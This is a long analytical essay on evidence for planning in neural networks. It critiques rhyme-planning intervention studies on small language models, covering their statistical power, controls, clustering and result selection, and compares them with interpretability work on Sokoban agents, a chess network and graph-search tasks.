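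This test is easy to pass, as Méloux and colleagues say, and Jacopin's sweeps illustrate why. The effect disappears in an untrained network, so the procedure alone doesn't create it. But a trained model that improvises would pass as easily as one that plans, because it too has learned which directions lead to which words. The random features were the more useful control here because they tested the explanation that was in doubt.

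Méloux and colleagues describe this kind of error as a mismatch between what researchers measure and what they claim. A position sweep measures where an intervention has the largest effect, but the claim is about where the model makes its choice. Collecting more data would make the measurement more precise without fixing this mismatch.

The controls can take little compute. A researcher who compares a real result with B random ones can obtain a p-value as low as 1/(B + 1), so 20 random draws are enough to get below 0.05. Méloux and colleagues add that several alternatives to a fully random network, such as resetting one block of layers or rotating the activations at one layer, need at most a single run of the model. They exempt exploratory work meant to produce hypotheses. This exemption covers much of the use of attribution graphs, but not the interventions that researchers use to confirm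 hypotheses drawn from a graph.

Choosing a fair threshold in advance can be difficult. Jacopin predicted before the experiment that no random draw would raise the target word's probability more than tenfold. This held only in Gemma. In the other two models the target words were "that" and "myself", and many random draws raised the probability of these common words 10 to 200 times above a tiny baseline. Jacopin disclosed the failed prediction and switched to a limit on the probability itself, which stayed below 0.00007 in all 60 draws.

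### The suppressed features were already off

In the small models, pushing down the features for the expected rhyme removed nothing. Jacopin checked these features at the last token, where the intervention worked, and found that their activations were all zero.

Setting an inactive feature to −10 only adds −10 times the feature's direction to the model's state. In that case, the experimenter has injected two directions, one towards "around" and one away from "-out" words, without removing anything the model had computed.

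The second direction can still matter a lot. When Jacopin left it out in three of the Qwen3 combinations, the effect kept 96% of its size in one, about a third in another and a fourteenth in the last. An experimenter who saw the last result might conclude that suppressing the model's own plan had been essential. The activity check, which only requires reading the features before changing them, rules this out.

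Although these features were inactive, other features at the newline could still have held a plan, so Jacopin examined every active feature at the newlines, at two tokens in the middle of lines and at the last token, for one prompt per combination. Jacopin counted a feature as plan-like if its direction pointed towards the coming rhyme. In Gemma, none of the active features at the newlines were plan-like, compared with 0.28% at the mid-line tokens. In Llama, 1.02% were plan-like at the newlines and 2.06% at the mid-line tokens.

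The published figures show a higher rate at the newline than mid-line in three of the five Qwen3 combinations, although Jacopin writes that this never happens. The differences are small. The largest in absolute terms, 0.76% at the newline against 0.69% mid-line, occurred in Qwen3 1.7B with the "-ation" rhyme. This was also the only combination in which any of the features marked for suppression were active at a newline, and setting them to negative values there had no effect on the injected word. These results do not show a concentration of rhyme features at the newline, but the search was narrow, with only one prompt for each combination.

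### The injected word opens the line

The sweeps are limited as a test of planning because each prompt stops just before the rhyme, when the model has only one word left to write and nothing to prepare. Jacopin therefore ended the prompts at the end of the third line, intervened at that newline and let the models write the whole fourth line. This setup matches the Haiku experiment more closely.

The test produced 8,640 lines across four combinations of model and transcoder, and compared unmodified lines with lines written under suppression, injection or both. In Gemma, with "around" injected and the "-out" features suppressed, 703 of 720 lines opened with "around", compared with no unmodified lines. In Llama, 470 of 540 lines opened with the injected word, "that", compared with one unmodified line.

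The effect ended after the first word. Gemma's line "Around the beach he soon found out" starts with the injected word but still rhymes with "about", as the poem required. Across all four combinations, the injected word appeared in 1,545 of the lines written with both changes, and it came first in 1,540 of them.

This is next-token capture. In this test the newline is also the last token of the prompt, where any intervention has the strongest effect. An experimenter who measured only whether the line changed, or whether it contained the injected word, would have reported nearly perfect success.

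Jacopin's software library, candle-mi, reprocesses the whole text for every new token and repeats the intervention each time. Later tokens could therefore attend to "around" at the altered newline throughout the rest of the line, but the model didn't use it to choose a rhyme.

A strong injection might have hidden a subtler effect by forcing the first word. Jacopin reports only one strength per combination for this test, and for "around" it was the strength that had worked best on the next word. But injecting the feature for "can" from a second Gemma transcoder, which has 2.5 million features, made only about half of the 720 lines open with that word. That left some 350 lines free to begin normally, yet none of the 720 ended in a rhyme for "can".

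The intervention didn't simply break the models either. Lines that used the same word three or more times were no more common than before, although Gemma's lines shortened from an average of 7.4 words to 6.1 in the "around" test.

The published lines from Claude 3.5 Haiku have the injected word at the end instead, so the mechanism that Jacopin found doesn't explain them.

### When the measure counts the injected word

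Jacopin had decided beforehand to count a line as redirected if its last word belonged to the injected rhyme group. For "around", this group includes "found" and "ground". By that measure, the intervention seemed to have a small effect in Gemma. Successes rose from 21 to 38 out of 720, a difference that would arise by chance about 3% of the time.

But the intervention had put "around" into nearly every line, and a line that starts with "around" can easily end with the same word or a similar sound. Such a line would count as a success even if the model hadn't planned the rhyme. Jacopin counted the lines again under stricter rules, several of which appear below.

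| Lines counted as successes | Unmodified | With both changes |
|---|---|---|
| Last word in the "-ound" group | 21 | 38 |
| Same, but the last word isn't "around" | 17 | 23 |
| Same as the first row, but "around" doesn't occur before the last word | 20 | 4 |
| Same as the row above, without very short or repetitive lines | 20 | 0 |
| Same as the first row, but "around" doesn't occur at all | 17 | 0 |

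Excluding lines that end in "around" itself leaves an increase that is well within chance. Also excluding lines that contain "around" earlier turns the increase into a decrease. Jacopin concludes that the intervention adds no genuine redirections and removes the ones Gemma produces on its own, such as "Her father was nowhere to be found."

The second half of that conclusion is too strong. Since 703 of the 720 lines contained "around", the last rule leaves only 17 lines that could count. At the unmodified rate of 17 in 720, we would expect fewer than one of them to end in the "-ound" group, so finding none is unsurprising. The intervention also biases the stricter rules, but toward undercounting, because they would exclude a valid line that began with "around" and led up to "found".

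The comparison of 17 with 23 is the fairest of these, and it shows no reliable effect. To separate the effect of the first word from that of the intervention, the experimenter could type "Around" at the start of the fourth line, leave the model unmodified and count how often the line ends in "-ound". If the steered lines ended that way more often than the unmodified model's lines, the injection would have had an effect beyond changing the first word.

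Jacopin did the recount after seeing the results and labels it exploratory. It hardly changes the main finding, because even the most generous count, 38 of 720, is about 5%, compared with the 70% of lines that ended with the injected word in the Haiku study.

### Copying the newline from another poem

All these tests depend on features, so they could have missed a plan in some other form. Jacopin therefore also used activation patching, copying the state at the newline, at every layer, from one poem to another. The poems differed only in the rhyme set by their third lines. Gemma 2 2B then wrote the fourth line.

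With the patch, the new line took the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 cases, compared with 4 of 1,260 without it. This difference could easily be chance. The original rhyme was also unaffected, appearing in 384 lines with the patch and 357 without it.

The patch's one clear effect was to make the new line open more often with the last word of the other poem's third line, which happened 33 times with the patch and 4 times without it. This is next-token capture again, in a much weaker form. It also shows that the newline carries some information about the word before it, though Gemma 2 2B doesn't use that information for the rhyme.

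Several checks support this negative result. Copying a poem's own state back into it changed nothing, as expected, and neither did patching a token in the middle of a line that both poems shared. An earlier version of the software failed the second check, which led Jacopin to find a bug in the code.

As in the patching experiments on larger models, Gemma 2 2B could still look up the original rhyme in the prompt. It also produced the required rhyme in only 28% of its unmodified lines, so the patch had few rhymes to redirect. Jacopin couldn't repeat the test on Llama 3.2 1B, which rhymed in at most 8% of lines on prompts of this kind.

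### One feature can change the effect ten-thousandfold

Jacopin found that the choice of injected feature mattered more than anything else in the procedure. In Qwen3 0.6B, injecting the feature that best represented the rhyme group raised the probability of the target word, "myself", by a factor of 3.5. Injecting the feature closest to "myself", with the same model, prompt and transcoder, raised it by a factor of 33,860. But with the "-teen" rhymes, the broader feature worked about three times better than the specific one.

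The best intervention strength also varied. It was 25 in the two combinations of model and rhyme with the strongest effects, but 1 in Qwen3 0.6B with the "-teen" rhyme, where every increase beyond 1 weakened the effect. Using a single strength for all the models would have underestimated the effect in most of them.

Even the rule for ranking features can reverse a conclusion. Jacopin compared two kinds of transcoder on Llama 3.2 1B by injecting the top five features from each. The cross-layer transcoder at first seemed useless, raising the target's probability by less than one in a million. But the ranking had counted only what each feature contributes to its own layer, not to later ones. After Jacopin corrected the ranking, the same transcoder raised the probability by about 0.9.

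These differences make weak results hard to interpret. The four smallest effects in the table all come from one family of BlueLightAI transcoders, so they may reflect the transcoders more than the models. Comparisons of model size have the same problem. Qwen3 0.6B showed larger relative effects than Qwen3 1.7B with both rhymes, but all four effects are far too small to change the text, so they are weak evidence that planning declines with size.

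They also make it easier to get a strong result by selecting the best settings. Jacopin points out that published results with one hand-picked feature per condition, including those from Haiku, hide this variation. To avoid this selection effect, an experimenter could choose the feature and strength using one set of poems and report the effect on another.

### The same sweeps, read as a replication

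Five months earlier, Jacopin had interpreted the same kind of sweep as a success. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) claimed the first independent replication of the Haiku planning site on open models. The paper used "prolepsis", the Greek word for anticipation, to mean that a model commits to a decision early and no later layer corrects it.

The April paper noted that Anthropic's site was the newline, while its own was the last token before the missing word. It still called that token the "planning site" and treated the distance as a minor difference, saying that the spike "replicates with identical geometry". The graph did have the same shape, but improvisation predicts a peak at the last token, so the difference in location would undermine the planning interpretation.

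The match between Gemma and Haiku looked closer because two different quantities both came to 70%. The Gemma figure is the share of sweeps in which the effect peaked at the last token (95 of 136), while the Haiku figure is the share of lines that ended in the injected word. Jacopin wrote that rates like Gemma's matched the Haiku figure, but acknowledged in a note under one of the paper's tables that the quantities differ. In 98 of the 136 Gemma sweeps, the injected word's probability stayed below one in a million.

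Jacopin also tried six methods that didn't use transcoder features in this way, including a form of activation patching, and none of them produced the target rhyme. In April, Jacopin concluded that these methods couldn't detect planning and that researchers needed cross-layer transcoders to see it. But the methods would have been just as likely to fail if there had been no plan to find. In September, Jacopin treated a failed patch as much stronger evidence against a plan at the newline.

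A software error had supported the first interpretation. Jacopin's detection code had given the transcoder the state after an MLP instead of the state before it. This made three rhyme features in Gemma seem active at the last token, with values of 0.98, 0.25 and 0.36, but all three were exactly zero when the code used the correct input. Jacopin found the error by checking how well the transcoder reproduced the MLP's output. It matched the output closely when given the correct input, but did worse than always predicting zero when given the wrong one.

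The error didn't affect the sweeps themselves, because injecting a feature doesn't require reading its activity. Jacopin has since added a correction to the April paper. Other faults were just as easy to miss. In Qwen3, the software at one point measured the probability of "self" when the target was "myself". A change in the supporting software also moved one of the main results on Llama from 0.777 to 0.687, even though the model's weights hadn't changed. The candle-mi documentation gives the newer figure, 0.69, and presents the sweep as a replication of the Haiku experiment.

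### "Not recovered" is not "refuted"

An earlier version of the September paper concluded that the small models improvise. After reviewers objected, Jacopin changed the verdict on the newline and the plan to "not recovered", meaning no test found them. Improvisation remains the simplest explanation, but it rests on a lack of evidence for anything else.

The most obvious limit is the size of these models, which means the results don't show whether Claude 3.5 Haiku plans. Jacopin estimates that Haiku is a hundred to a thousand times larger, though Anthropic hasn't published the figure. The results fit the larger studies of open models, in which small models show little sign of planning and *Where's the Plan?* found an effective newline only in a 27-billion-parameter model.

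Jacopin's method of finding features is a separate limitation. Using a larger model wouldn't remove it, because the method might miss the newline features even in Haiku. Patching avoids this problem, but Jacopin could use it on only one model.

Other tasks didn't help because the models weren't good enough at them. Jacopin tried having them navigate a grid, where a plan would be easier to define than in verse, but they failed at the task, so it couldn't show whether they planned.

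## How many poems, samples and models are enough?

When Jacopin had models write whole lines, they produced 8,640, but no model continued more than four poems. The 70% figure for Claude 3.5 Haiku comes from 25 poems but only two injected words, so which study is larger depends on the conclusion someone wants to draw.

### Four sample sizes in one experiment

An experiment on rhyme planning has four sample sizes. The number of lines per prompt determines how precisely researchers can estimate an intervention's effect on that prompt. They need more prompts to generalise to other poems, more inserted concepts to generalise to other words, and more models to generalise to other models. A large sample of one kind doesn't make up for a small sample of another.

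| Experiment | Lines per prompt | Prompts | Inserted concepts | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues, carrot couplet | 500 | 1 | Several | 1 |
| Lindsey and colleagues, other poems | Not reported | 25 | 2 words | 1 |
| Maar and colleagues, rhyme steering | 50 | 20 for each pair of rhymes | 20 pairs of rhymes | 23 |
| *Where's the Plan?*, patching | 20 | 5 pairs | 5 rhymes | 14 |
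| Jacopin, whole lines | 180 | 1 to 4 | 1 for each model and transcoder | 3 |

The last column overstates the variety of models, since most of the 23 are base and instruction-trained versions of the same models. The models also aren't a random sample, so "one model in fourteen" describes only the models listed, not the share of all language models that use the newline.

### What the 70% could mean

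If the 70% means 35 of 50 lines, one for each word in each poem, a 95% interval gives the range of underlying rates that fit this result reasonably well. The Wilson interval, a standard choice for proportions, is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed proportion, n is the number of independent trials and z is 1.96. For 35 of 50, it runs from about 56% to 81%. With 25 independent trials, it would run from about 50% to 84%. Since 70% of 25 is 17.5, the second figure can't be an exact count of single lines. But it would be the right interval if "rabbit" and "green" always succeeded or failed together in a given poem, because the second word would then add no information. Lindsey and colleagues don't state which case applies.

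The more familiar interval, which relies on a normal approximation, is less reliable for samples this small. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested it on simulated results with known true rates. With 100 examples, nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Wilson intervals and simple Bayesian ones did better. When every trial succeeds or every trial fails, the normal-approximation interval also shrinks to a single point, which wrongly suggests certainty.

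These intervals don't measure how often the lines would have ended in "rabbit" or "green" without the injection, and they don't apply to other words. Two words are far too few to show whether nouns are easier to place at the end of a line than adjectives, or common words easier than rare ones.

### Five hundred lines from one poem

An intervention may succeed nearly always in one poem and almost never in another. Sampling more lines from the first poem won't reveal this. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two sources of uncertainty for test questions, and the same formula works for poems:

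variance of the estimated average = (V + S/K) / n

Here n is the number of poems and K is the number of lines from each. V measures how much the success rate varies between poems, and S measures the average variation among lines from the same poem. Increasing K reduces only the second term.

In Miller's example, success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, so V is 1/12 and S is 1/6. The table applies those values to four ways of generating 500 lines. The standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the true average over all poems.

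| Poems | Lines per poem | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 29 |
| 25 | 20 | 6.1 |
| 100 | 5 | 3.4 |
| 500 | 1 | 2.2 |

Treating 500 lines from one poem as independent would give a standard error of about 2.2 points, when the real one is 29. The 500 samples of the carrot couplet therefore measure that couplet precisely, but we can learn almost nothing from them about the average over other poems.

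### A hundred lines from five pairs

Ma and Rui's patching results in *Where's the Plan?* each rest on five pairs of prompts with 20 lines per pair. Lines from the same pair share their subject, their wording and the two competing rhymes, so they tend to succeed or fail together. Statisticians call such groups clusters, and measure the loss of information with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

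Here m is the number of lines per cluster. The correlation ρ is 0 if lines from the same pair are no more alike than lines from different pairs, and 1 if they always have the same outcome. With m = 20 and an assumed ρ of 0.2, the design effect is 4.8, so 100 lines from five pairs carry as much information as about 21 independent lines. Sampling more lines per pair would hardly help, because k clusters can never carry more information than k/ρ independent lines, which is 25 for five pairs.

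The effective sample size depends heavily on ρ, which differs widely between tasks. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured it at about 0.74 for variants of the same school mathematics problem and 0.04 for programming tasks from the same code repository. Ma and Rui's 100 lines would be worth about 7 independent lines if ρ were 0.74 and about 59 if it were 0.04.

For their layer-by-layer results, Ma and Rui treat the pair as the independent unit. They use the cluster bootstrap, repeatedly drawing five pairs at random, allowing repeats, and recalculating the rate each time. This gives an interval of 48% to 78% around the 63% peak in Gemma-3-27B. That width corresponds to a ρ of roughly 0.1, though five pairs are too few to estimate ρ well. For the patches at all layers at once, they treat the 100 lines as independent, which gives 57% to 75% around a rate of 67%.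 If the 100 lines carried only as much information as about 21 independent ones, the interval would be about 46% to 83%. Either way, Gemma-3-27B's rate is far above those of the other models, which were 7% or less.

The cluster bootstrap is too optimistic when there are few clusters. Qiu drew sets of 100 mathematics problems from only 10 templates and found that nominal 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true score 85% of the time. Intervals that ignored the clusters contained it only 51% of the time. The bootstrap is also unreliable when there are no successes. For the newline in Gemma-3 4B and 12B, Ma and Rui's layer-by-layer intervals run from 0% to 0%, even though failure on five pairs doesn't rule out success on a sixth.

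Such errors are also common outside rhyme experiments. Miller found that accounting for clusters tripled the standard error on one reading test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

### What a failure can exclude

If an intervention succeeds at rate p, the chance of no successes in n independent lines is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper end of a 95% interval is the rate at which this chance falls to 2.5%:

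p = 1 − 0.025^(1/n)

This is about 17% for 20 lines and about 0.5% for 720 lines. Twenty failures in a row are therefore compatible with an intervention that works one time in six.

Jacopin's first whole-line test used one poem and 20 lines per condition. Even if no unmodified lines had the injected rhyme, 8 of the 20 modified lines would have needed it for the two confidence intervals to separate, so the test could have missed any effect below 40%. After a reviewer asked for a power calculation, which estimates the chance that an experiment will detect an effect of a given size, Jacopin reran the Gemma test with four poems, three random seeds and 60 lines per run, or 720 lines per condition. The smallest detectable redirect rates fell to between 1.3% and 6.1%, depending on the model and transcoder. The rerun also showed that the injected word was appearing at the start of the line. The earlier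 version had reported an apparent loss of ordinary rhymes in Llama, but that result didn't hold up.

Those detection limits still assume that the lines are independent. If ρ is 0.2, 720 lines from four poems give about as much information as 20 independent lines, and the upper limit would rise back to near 17%. The true ρ may well be lower when almost every line fails. In either case, the test rules out a rate close to Haiku's 70% for these models and prompts, but the "below 2%" limit applies only to the four poems tested.

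Researchers can also plan the size of a comparison in advance. Suppose they inject a planned-word feature and a control feature into the same poems. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of δ at the usual 5% significance level, Miller's formula requires

n = 7.85 × (D + 2S/K) / δ²

poems, where D measures how much the difference between the two features' success rates varies from poem to poem. If each feature's success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, with a correlation of 0.5 between the two, D is 1/12. (Miller's own example has 1/9, which doesn't follow from those assumptions.) With 20 lines per poem and feature, 25 poems are enough to detect a difference of 18 percentage points. Detecting 10 points takes about 80 poems. With 25 poems, no number of lines would bring the detectable difference below 16 points.

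Even with one line per poem and feature, 25 poems would usually be enough to detect a difference of 36 percentage points. The Haiku study had enough poems to show that the injection worked if a control feature rarely changed the ending, but its 70% result has no control to compare it with.

### Choosing the result after seeing it

All these calculations assume that researchers would have reported the result whatever it was. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of the field, warns that many interpretability findings rest on small sets of examples, which may have been cherry-picked.

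Testing only the poems that show planned-word features can inflate the success rate. Lindsey and colleagues found these features in about half of the poems they investigated, but didn't say how many they investigated. If they found them in 10 of 20, the confidence interval would run from 30% to 70%. Suppose a later study finds such features in half its poems, tests only those, and changes the ending in 80% of them. The study would then have shown the effect in 40% of all its poems, so reporting only the 80% would be misleading. Haiku's 70% avoids this problem because the researchers chose the poems for the injections at random.

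Picking the best of many layers can also exaggerate an effect. Suppose patching did nothing, 2% of lines took the new rhyme anyway, and each of Gemma-3-27B's 62 layers was tested on 100 independent lines. The best layer would still show a rate of 6% or more about three times in five. Ma and Rui chose their peak layer using the same five pairs on which they measured its effect, so the 63% they report for it is probably somewhat too high. Chance can't explain most of that effect, because patching all layers at once redirected 67% of lines, and that requires no choice of layer. Even with only five pairs, they could have avoided the problem by choosing the layer on four, testing it on the fifth, and repeating this for each pair.

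Keeping the two sets apart takes some care. In an early analysis, Qiu split the problem templates at each difficulty level into a small group and a large one, then found that most of the original questions behind the small group also appeared in the large group at a different level. A rhyme study would have the same overlap if rewordings of one first line ended up in both sets.

Experimenters can also choose how to define success. Hanna and Ameisen's steering worked in up to 40% of lines, or 60% if a matching vowel counted as a rhyme. In the Haiku study, if three of the 35 successes were near misses such as "hare", counting only the exact word would lower the rate from 70% to 64%. Either a strict or a loose definition is acceptable, but an experimenter who chooses after seeing both results can pick the one that gives the higher rate.

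Researchers can guard against this by pre-registering, which means recording their predictions, measures and thresholds before they run the experiment. Jacopin registered the criteria for the whole-line test, including twelve comparisons of how often the models kept the original rhyme. Twelve independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm 46% of the time, so Jacopin divided the threshold by twelve. One result still passed: injecting "around" into Gemma reduced the lines with the original rhyme from 220 to 164 out of 720. But the number rose in some poems and fell in others, so the small p-value reflects the number of lines more than any consistent effect.

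More data can't correct for a choice of method. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) ran a pre-registered study of automated searches for the parts of GPT-2 small that perform a simple grammatical task. Mahale combined settings from published software in 15,840 ways, of which 7,561 produced a conclusion. Two randomly chosen combinations disagreed 73% of the time. The two most common conclusions were that early layers perform the task and that late layers do. Using the same evaluation measure reduced disagreement to 59%, while using the same sample of prompts reduced it by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The rhyme studies use different methods, but they involve similar choices, such as the layer and strength of the intervention and the rule for counting a rhyme.

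### What one good example can show

One well-documented poem is enough to refute the claim that a program trained to predict the next word never chooses a later word in advance, and 24 more poems would add little. More work on the same poem, with repeated sampling, controls and several kinds of intervention, would strengthen the counterexample most. The 500 samples of the carrot couplet do this well. Lindsey and colleagues defend the approach by comparing their method to a microscope, which people judge by the discoveries it makes possible.

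Even a careful demonstration that a model planned ahead in one case doesn't show how often it does so. The carrot couplet is an especially poor guide because the researchers selected cases in which their tools had found something. The mechanism may also vary from prompt to prompt. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much individual connections in GPT-2 small affected its output on simple tasks. The effect of a typical connection varied between prompts by about half its average size. They recommend repeating an analysis on at least 100 resampled sets of prompts and reporting how much the result changes.

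One success can show that a model is able to plan. Failures, however many there are, can only put an upper limit on how often the tested kind of planning occurs, so they can't show that the model never plans.

Testing whether planning increases with model size requires comparing how often each model plans, so every model needs to be tested on enough poems. Five pairs were enough to distinguish Gemma-3-27B's 67% from Llama-3 70B's 2%, but too few to show whether Qwen3 4B, at 7%, uses the newline more than Qwen3 8B, at 2%.

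## What does the evidence look like when the right plan is known?

A couplet about a carrot can end well on "rabbit", "habit" or some other word, so there is no single correct plan to look for in Claude 3.5 Haiku at the line break. When a puzzle has a known solution, an experimenter can look for the right moves in a network's activations, check whether they fit together, and distinguish a bad plan from no plan. Researchers have done this with networks that play Sokoban and chess, and with language models that look for a path through a graph.

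### Reading a route from a Sokoban player

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small grid with walls. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error, with no built-in search procedure or model of the rules. Before each move, the network runs its three layers three times. The researchers call each run a tick.

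They say an agent plans if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. To find such sequences, they chose two concepts that apply to every square of the board:

- the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square;
- the direction in which it will next push a box off the square.

Each concept can be up, down, left, right or never. Linear probes given only the activations at one square predicted both concepts far better than similar probes given the board. The researchers took the labels from what the agent later did, so the probes predict the agent's own plan, whether good or bad. The experimenter can then judge the plan by drawing the predicted directions on the board as arrows and checking whether they lead each box to a target.

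Over the first few ticks, the arrows grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets until they meet. In one level, the arrows first led a box into a corridor on the shortest route to a target. Pushing the box there would have blocked the corridor and cut the agent off from another box. Within a few ticks, the arrows had switched to a longer route that worked. In other levels, the arrows first led two boxes to the same target, then redirected one of them.

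The researchers selected these examples from levels they designed by hand, but they also measured the improvement over 1,000 episodes. They made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks, and the decoded plans matched its later moves better over those ticks. In another test, the obvious first push blocked a corridor that had a box at its far end. To solve at least half of these levels, the agent needed no pauses when the corridor was 2 squares long and three when it was 14 squares long. A search that works back from the far end would need this extra time, but a simple rule against blocking corridors would not.

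### Changing the route

Bush and colleagues then built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to squares on the short route, and its direction for the necessary turn at the start of the long route. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. The table gives the success rates in percent, with random directions of similar size as a control.

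| Layer changed | Agent's route, probe direction | Agent's route, random direction | Box's route, probe direction | Box's route, random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

Random directions, used as a control, often worked too, so disturbance alone can put the agent on the long route. The strongest results were still far better than the control's. They are also more informative than making a line end in "green" by injecting "green", because the researchers marked only the start of the long route and the agent had to find the rest.

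An earlier study, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), had less success changing the agent's own movements. Its probe could predict them, but using the probe to change them worked in at most 20.7% of cases. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, note that the representation of the agent's path affects its next move only when the agent isn't pushing a box. This may explain the difference, since Bush and colleagues tested that representation where the agent could walk freely.

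Taufeeque and colleagues went beyond probes and examined the weights of a network with the same design. They found that individual channels, each a grid of activations laid out like the board, store the planned route. Erasing what 59 of these "path channels" had carried over from the previous step reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%, while erasing 37 non-path channels reduced it by 10.5%.

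The weights also show how the network revises a route. Some of them extend a path one square at a time. Obstacles produce negative values, which the same weights pass back along the path, erasing its last few steps so that another route can take over. Weights that extend paths also appear in four other separately trained networks.

### The chess network that looks two moves ahead

The main precedent is *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024), which studies the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. The engine normally combines a neural network with a search program, but the study used the network alone, which chooses a move in a single pass. The network is a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so a future move already has a place in the network, at the square where the piece will land. A couplet is different because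 the position of the rhyme word doesn't exist yet when the model processes the line break.

The researchers used about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network didn't, each with one winning line of play. They counted both players' moves, so the third move is the player's second. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board that altered Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network. They then patched Leela's activations from the changed board into its run on the original board, one square at a time.

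In layer 10, patching the landing square of the third move reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 13%. The researchers compared this with the effect of patching each of 61 other squares, leaving out the changed square and the landing square of the first move. Among those 61, the square with the largest effect in each puzzle reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

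The researchers also found an attention head that carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Setting just that connection, one of about 1.5 million attention values, to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A probe predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a copy of the network with random weights.

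The puzzles favour look-ahead because the researchers excluded those that a weaker network could solve and those that Leela got wrong. The researchers also followed only one line of play per puzzle, so they couldn't tell whether Leela compares several lines.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found evidence that Leela uses information about the fifth move and, more weakly, the seventh. Cruz also collected 609 positions with two lines of play that were about equally good. Patching the landing square of one line's third move often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other line. Leela's choice between the two first moves therefore seems to depend on what each leads to. Cruz adds that the results can't rule out sophisticated pattern matching.

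### Finding the right move and playing another

Leela sometimes finds the winning move but doesn't play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied a version of the logit lens to each layer and found 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer favored the correct move but the final output did not. They repeated the original chess study's tests on these puzzles and still found look-ahead. Probes decoded the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles, and patching that move's landing square still had an unusually large effect.

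The last layers seem to favor safe moves, but 87.3% of these puzzles require a sacrifice. When the researchers steered the network away from one such tendency, reducing the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. They had chosen the steering settings on a separate set of puzzles, where steering in random directions worked much less well.

Researchers can recognise this failure only if they know the right move. If a language model represented "rabbit" at the line break but ended the line with another word, it might have abandoned a plan to use "rabbit" or never had one. Negative results are also hard to interpret, because a rhyme intervention that fails to change the ending could still have changed a plan that later layers overrode.

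### How many steps can a language model plan silently?

*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) tests language models on a puzzle in which doing better than chance requires looking ahead. The model reads a list of connections that form a star, with several equally long branches leading out from a central node. It is also given the node at the end of one branch and must name the first node on that branch, without writing anything before its answer. Only the connections distinguish the right first node from the others, so the model has to trace them.

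The depth is the number of nodes on each branch after the centre. At depth 2, the answer is the node next to the target, so the researchers started at depth 3. They trained each model on a single depth and rewarded only the final answer, so the model couldn't learn easier problems first. They tested stars with 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 branches.

| Model | Training or prompt | Greatest depth above chance |
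|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, 1.6 million parameters | Trained from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | Fine-tuned | 3 |
| Qwen 3-32B and GPT-4o | Fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, with reasoning turned off | No examples | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, with reasoning turned off | A few examples in the prompt | 7 |

These figures are generous, because a model was counted as reaching a depth if it clearly beat chance with at least one number of branches. Larger models did much better with many branches but only slightly better with long ones. The newest model in the study is GPT-5.4, from March 2026, which the researchers couldn't fine-tune.

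Models seem to struggle mainly with learning the method. Those that had learned it on shorter problems could solve some problems of depth 8, although training directly on depths 6 to 8 never worked. Models taught to write out the path from the target back to the centre solved problems of depth 20, the greatest depth tested, after only 20 training updates.

The transformer design doesn't impose such a low limit either. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) describes a construction in which each added layer doubles the distance a transformer can look ahead, so five doublings would cover 32 steps. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024), transformers learned to search graphs when trained on suitable examples, but the task became steadily harder as the graphs grew, and larger models didn't help.

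The model's errors show how far it planned without writing out its steps. When Xu and colleagues tested the fine-tuned Qwen 2.5-7B on problems too deep for it, 95% of its errors were nodes on the correct branch. The model had apparently worked backward from the target and stopped before reaching the first node. When a model ends a couplet with a bad word, we have no comparable way to measure partial success.

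This ceiling isn't evidence against planning in verse, because going from the sound of "grab it" to "rabbit", and from "rabbit" to "like a", takes only a few dependent steps. But the graph task doesn't show that a model can keep a plan while it writes, because the task's answer is a single node.

### Does the network weigh alternatives?

The Sokoban network provides the clearest example of a choice between two plans. Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with two equally good routes for one box. The network's representations of both routes were active at first, but the slightly stronger one then suppressed the other. When the researchers removed the weights through which the two compete, both stayed active.

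Even this weighing is limited, because the network doesn't calculate each route's length. It tends to take the route that connects to the target first, which is usually the shorter one. The researchers used this tendency to make the agent take the longer of two paths. The star graphs don't require any weighing, since only one path leads back from the target.

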